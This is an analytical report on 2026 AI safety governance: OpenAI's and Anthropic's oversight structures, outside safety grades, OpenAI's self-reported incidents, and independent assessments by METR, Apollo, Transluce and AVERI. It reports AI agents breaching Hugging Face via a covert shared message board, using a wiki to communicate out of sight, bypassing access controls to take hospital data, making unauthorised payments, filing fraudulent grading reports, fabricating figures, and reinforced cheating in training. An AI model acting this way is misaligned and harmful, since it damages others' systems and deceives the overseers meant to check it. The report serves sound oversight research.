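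OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay models. In May 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This matters more than a written power that nobody has tried to use. But OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or why, so the delays could have cost it very little or a great deal.

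Not For Private Gain found several reasons to doubt that the committee could win a serious fight:

- Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have any staff of their own.
- Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation by late October 2026, but had not named one by September.
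- Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.
- OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its power of approval.

It is also unclear what the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation of the breach.

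The law backs only some of OpenAI's promises. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can penalise it for violating that framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. California therefore probably could not have enforced the rule that OpenAI followed in August.

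Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, who may not directly own shares in the company, elect a majority of its board. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's prospectus, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This structure should protect Anthropic's safety spending from shareholders who want higher profits. It offers less protection if the founders themselves decide that a safety measure costs too much, because the trustees' main power is to replace directors who neglect safety, and they don't approve each release. The trust has appointed directors but is not publicly known to have delayed a model. It already existed when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so the trustees either accepted that change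 or failed to prevent it.

### Outside grades and the November statement

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

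| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

("Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing catastrophes from much more powerful AI.)

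The panel called even the leading companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Anthropic came first overall, although the panel criticised it for withdrawing its promise to pause. OpenAI had scored C+ in the previous edition. The panel wants OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards for new models.

The grades are informed opinions and do not measure how safe any model is. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the panel disagreed. Companies that publish more also have more chances to earn credit. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. One panellist, Sneha Revanur,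 founded Encode, a group that helped write the Not For Private Gain report. These features probably had little effect on the ranking, but the institute campaigns on AI and is not a neutral examiner.

The index also doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach or OpenAI's slowdown, the year's hardest test of in-house safety programmes, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before they happened.

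On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. The organisers said more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

The statement is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, because the best company in a poor group can still be unsafe. Both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, signed it, probably for very different reasons. The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds little evidence about the company's conduct. Anthropic could answer the charge of racing with the argument it gave for dropping the promise, that if less careful companies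 will build such systems anyway, it may be better for a more careful one to get there first. This argument worries critics because every developer can tell itself the same thing.

### What self-reported failures can show

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had listed 19 cases of its own models misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. A third, whose job was to grade other models' work, tried to submit fraudulent reports.

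These accounts are probably true, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent them. A developer might gain from making its models seem powerful, but several of the cases are merely embarrassing. One model made up financial figures for a county in California, and another invented a source because its instructions required one.

OpenAI started the list only after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and were using it as a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

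OpenAI does not seem to have broken a clear rule. According to SiliconANGLE, it had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach, which companies have established procedures for handling, but it had treated the forum edits as misalignment, for which there were no such procedures. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the forum incident did not clearly fit either category.

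On 17 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing such cases, along with the first six reports. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The new rules are voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold a case (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

Published cases are also a poor way to compare companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the counts don't show that its models misbehave more often. Customers or regulators who punished companies according to such counts would mostly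 be punishing them for being open.

Outsiders can estimate how many incidents a company leaves out by comparing its published list with incidents they find independently. Suppose they find ten incidents and the company has already published eight of them. If it publishes other incidents at the same rate, a published list of 19 incidents would suggest about 24 in total. If it had published only two of the ten, the same list would suggest about 95.

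Only two clear cases at OpenAI test this, and outsiders reported both first. Two cases are too few for an estimate, and they differ. OpenAI knew about the forum and kept quiet, but it realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach. Outsiders are also more likely to notice incidents that affect other people's systems than ones that stay inside the company.

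A company can publish only what it has noticed, so a developer that monitored very little could publish everything it knew and still have a short list. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but OpenAI learned of some of them only in August or September, because its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The cases may cluster in early summer because OpenAI searched its old records more carefully after the breach, not because its models behaved worse in those months.

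## What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI compiled its list of incidents from its own records. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it let outsiders examine some of those records. Developers gave third-party assessors much more access over the following months, but still largely decided what the assessors could see.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the breach. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood researcher under contract to METR. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI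 invited them back twice because the data they had received was too limited.

The team concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. It reconstructed the board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. OpenAI had disclosed the board at a security conference three weeks earlier, so the investigation mainly confirmed and expanded the company's account. OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so the team could check the company's interpretation of them more easily than their completeness.

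The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reprints the report's opening, says the investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It also says METR took no payment from OpenAI.

The most important exclusion in the scope agreed on 29 July was that the team would not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI could address it. OpenAI looked into this itself and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". OpenAI's own training had apparently encouraged the kind of conduct that led to the breach. Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency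 services office on AI, called for a "third-party deep dive" into these findings.

OpenAI had understandable reasons for the exclusion. Its training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and six days would have been too short to investigate them properly. But as a result, the public has only OpenAI's word for why the agents acted as they did, even though it has an independent account of what they did. The cause matters more than the behaviour itself for predicting whether something similar will happen again.

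According to METR's *Updates*, two researchers later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Embedded assessors have more access because they work inside the company and can see some of its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles give the company time to fix problems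 before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope OpenAI set out for each.

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff or duration | What it will publish |
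|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring | Not announced | Findings, after any redactions |
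| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A report covering released models only |

METR can examine a training run, which begins to fill the gap left by the summer investigation. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the model at several stages of training. But the run is OpenAI's largest to date, not the one that contributed to the Hugging Face breach.

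Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will see raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), transcripts from training and selected internal tests. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

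OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle secret models, but a company that approves its own examiners could use that power to keep out a critic. OpenAI's protocol also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments either. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much more like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in favour of its independence, but its position still differs from that of a nonprofit that refuses OpenAI's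 money.

Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI sees them first. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

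Transluce's public report is more restricted, since it can't include any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap could be serious, because the unnamed model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack seems to have been an internal one, and OpenAI's agents can do harm before any customer has used them. However, Transluce will send its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to stop a release.

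### Altman's promise and the response

Researchers quickly compared the programme with what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

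Conversations with staff matter because assessors don't always know what to ask for. An engineer who thinks a test was badly designed can quickly tell them, whereas documents may never mention the problem. Employees are also less likely to raise serious concerns if the company has to know about the conversation first.

NPR also quoted Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had since fired him and two other safety employees. Korbak called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He is not a neutral witness, because he is in a dispute with the company, but he had seen an outside investigation from OpenAI's side.

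OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

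That is a fair defence of the programme as a pilot, which gives outsiders more access than they had a year earlier. It does not defend the promise well, because Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI does not really dispute this in its reply.

The complaints had grown by early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

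Suppose a model's training has ten parts, one of which taught the model to hide its behaviour, and nobody knows which. An assessor that sees one part chosen at random has a 10% chance of seeing the right one, however good its methods are. If it is allowed to choose, it can improve those odds by picking the most suspicious part. Otherwise, a clean result on one part would be weak evidence about the whole model, and readers might easily take it to mean more.

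In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. Apollo went ahead partly because OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly how its work was limited (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo has already used that right, which suggests that it has some value.

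### Anthropic's programme

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, so the team doesn't depend on a list of approved contacts.

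Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

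Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and sells services built on Claude. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on this income, but it benefits if customers trust Claude.

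Outside checks depend on more than access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, stresses the evaluators' expertise and whether others can repeat their tests. Tests are hard to repeat if the evidence stays secret, as it did in METR's next large report on Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing.

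The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful company do the same. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to weigh it. Other experts' opinions would be most useful in such cases, but they can't offer any without seeing the evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell Claude, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

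METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

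Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, which is some of the better evidence that an assessor can criticise a developer and keep working with it. But Anthropic did not have to withdraw a model over either disagreement, so it is harder to know what would happen after a finding that would cost the company more.

METR also compared four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. A company that refuses to join a shared exercise like this is more likely to attract attention, but participation was voluntary, and the developers with the worst safety grades did not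 take part.

### AVERI's double-blind test

An assessor that sends its questions to a developer's model usually reveals them to the developer, which could then train on them. Suppose a model responds safely to 60 of 100 dangerous requests. If the developer trains it on 40 of the 100 until it responds safely to all 40, and it still responds safely to 60% of the rest, its score rises to 76 even though it is no safer on requests it hasn't seen.

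The assessor could avoid this by running the model itself, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone with a copy could run the model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and AVERI, the auditing institute run by Miles Brundage, tried a way around this problem. MINT Lab describes their approach in detail.

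Google and AVERI used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. Both first approved the code that would run there. Google then supplied its encrypted model weights, and AVERI supplied its encrypted questions. Google could keep parts of its code secret, but those parts could call only approved functions, none of which could send data out over the network. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

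The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in a family from 2025. AVERI took its questions from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. The lawyers and code reviewers cost more than the encryption, which probably added less than 5% to the computing cost.

The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite in a form AVERI could check, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also produced and verified the record showing that the right code had run.

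AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public learned only that the method worked. The two sides decide in advance who receives the results and could have agreed to publish them, so the secrecy had little to do with the technology. Even a published score would show only how the model answered a set of questions, not how Google trained it or used it internally.

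### Who pays the assessors

Who pays an assessor matters when readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

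Staying independent of developers' money hasn't left METR, the best-known assessor, short of funds. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, about seven times what the AI Safety Fund has received from all its donors since 2023.

AVERI takes no money from AI developers or their executives, and it was not paid for the Gemini test. It does accept free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR also accepts significant amounts of free model use.

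Free model use probably doesn't give developers much power over a well-funded assessor. If METR used 100 billion tokens a year at $35 per million, the average price estimated earlier for Mythos Preview, the tokens would cost $3.5 million, which METR could pay. A smaller assessor with a budget of $5 million would be in a much weaker position, because losing its free tokens could end most of its work. Even METR can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

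Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has instead accepted commissions from developers. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Early versions of its paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored about 2%.

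OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch kept back a separate set for checking, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time o3 launched. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

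There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. But that was a different version of the model, with less computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap is weak evidence of cheating. The affair damaged the score's value as independent evidence. Readers had assumed that no developer had the answers to FrontierMath, and they could not allow for OpenAI's role because they didn't know about it.

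Epoch later published who owned the problems and who could see them. That fixed the lack of disclosure but not the conflict of interest, since a developer still paid for a test on which it wanted its model to do well. METR's and AVERI's rules would have ruled out the arrangement. They would also have made FrontierMath harder to fund, because expert mathematicians are expensive.

### Donations that depend on AI companies' value

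An organisation that refuses money from AI developers can still receive money from their shareholders. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's rule about employees doesn't cover investors, and a rule that did would exclude many of the people who care enough about AI risk to pay for this work.

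Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a larger example. It is one of the biggest charitable funders of AI safety research and has been a major supporter of Redwood Research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic.

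Moskovitz and Tuna responded to the conflict by moving their Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Any gains would then go to charity, which is a good answer to the accusation that they fund safety research to enrich themselves. But they still have the same incentive as the OpenAI Foundation, because the charity has less to give if Anthropic's value falls.

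The incentive was probably weak in this case because most of the couple's wealth came from Facebook, not Anthropic. But Anthropic's value has risen steeply since early 2025, so the stake may now matter much more.

The pledges of Anthropic's founders could make the problem much larger. Each of the seven has promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's prospectus. If their shares were worth $50 billion in total (an invented figure), the pledges would come to $40 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost future recipients $4 billion, more than 50 times what METR raised in its record half-year. Not all of the money would go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed everything else assessors receive.

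METR's rule would stop a founder from giving to it directly, though the wording seems to allow a grant from a foundation that a founder funded but did not direct. If several large foundations held Anthropic shares, an assessor's funding could depend on the company's value even if the assessor took no money from the company or its staff. This could affect which researchers get funded, even if the researchers themselves never think about it. The foundations might prefer people who expect careful companies to succeed, much as drug companies funded scientists whose methods already suited them.

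Donors can reply that the alternative might be no money at all. Few people without ties to the industry have wanted to pay for tests of frontier models, and governments have been slow. The record so far is also somewhat reassuring. METR has an Anthropic investor among its funders, yet it publicly said that Anthropic's risk report didn't support its conclusion. One case isn't enough to predict how a field funded mostly by Anthropic shares would behave. Foundations could reduce the risk by selling the shares early and diversifying, though they would miss out on further gains if Anthropic kept growing.

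### Who held each control

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the questions and people | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who must act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Not OpenAI; METR took no payment | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood and agreed the scope with them | OpenAI | The investigators, after redactions | Nobody; OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Transluce and METR take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | OpenAI selects the assessors and agrees the scope; it also approves Transluce's staff | OpenAI | The assessors, after redactions; Transluce may not report on internal-only models | Nobody, unless OpenAI's safety committee steps in |
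| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic selects the evaluator; METR reaches its own conclusions | Anthropic | METR, after redactions in set categories | Nobody; Anthropic decides |
| Double-blind Gemini test | Not Google; AVERI took no payment | AVERI, using MLCommons' questions | Google | AVERI and Google published the method but no score | Nobody; Google decides |

Developers control access in all four cases, and they hold this power more consistently than any other. They have largely given up paying the assessors, at least the nonprofits, and they share control over publication. Access also affects the other controls. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to look into how training led to it, so OpenAI had no finding on that question to censor.

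Nobody outside the companies can require them to act on what assessors find, except the OpenAI Foundation's committee, most of whose members also sit on OpenAI's board. An assessor can still publicise a finding that a developer ignores, but it needs access to the evidence to make that finding.

Some of this access may soon become mandatory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. From 2028, the Illinois law will give auditors a right to the material they reasonably need. Neither has yet been tested by a developer refusing an assessor's demand for records of a training run.
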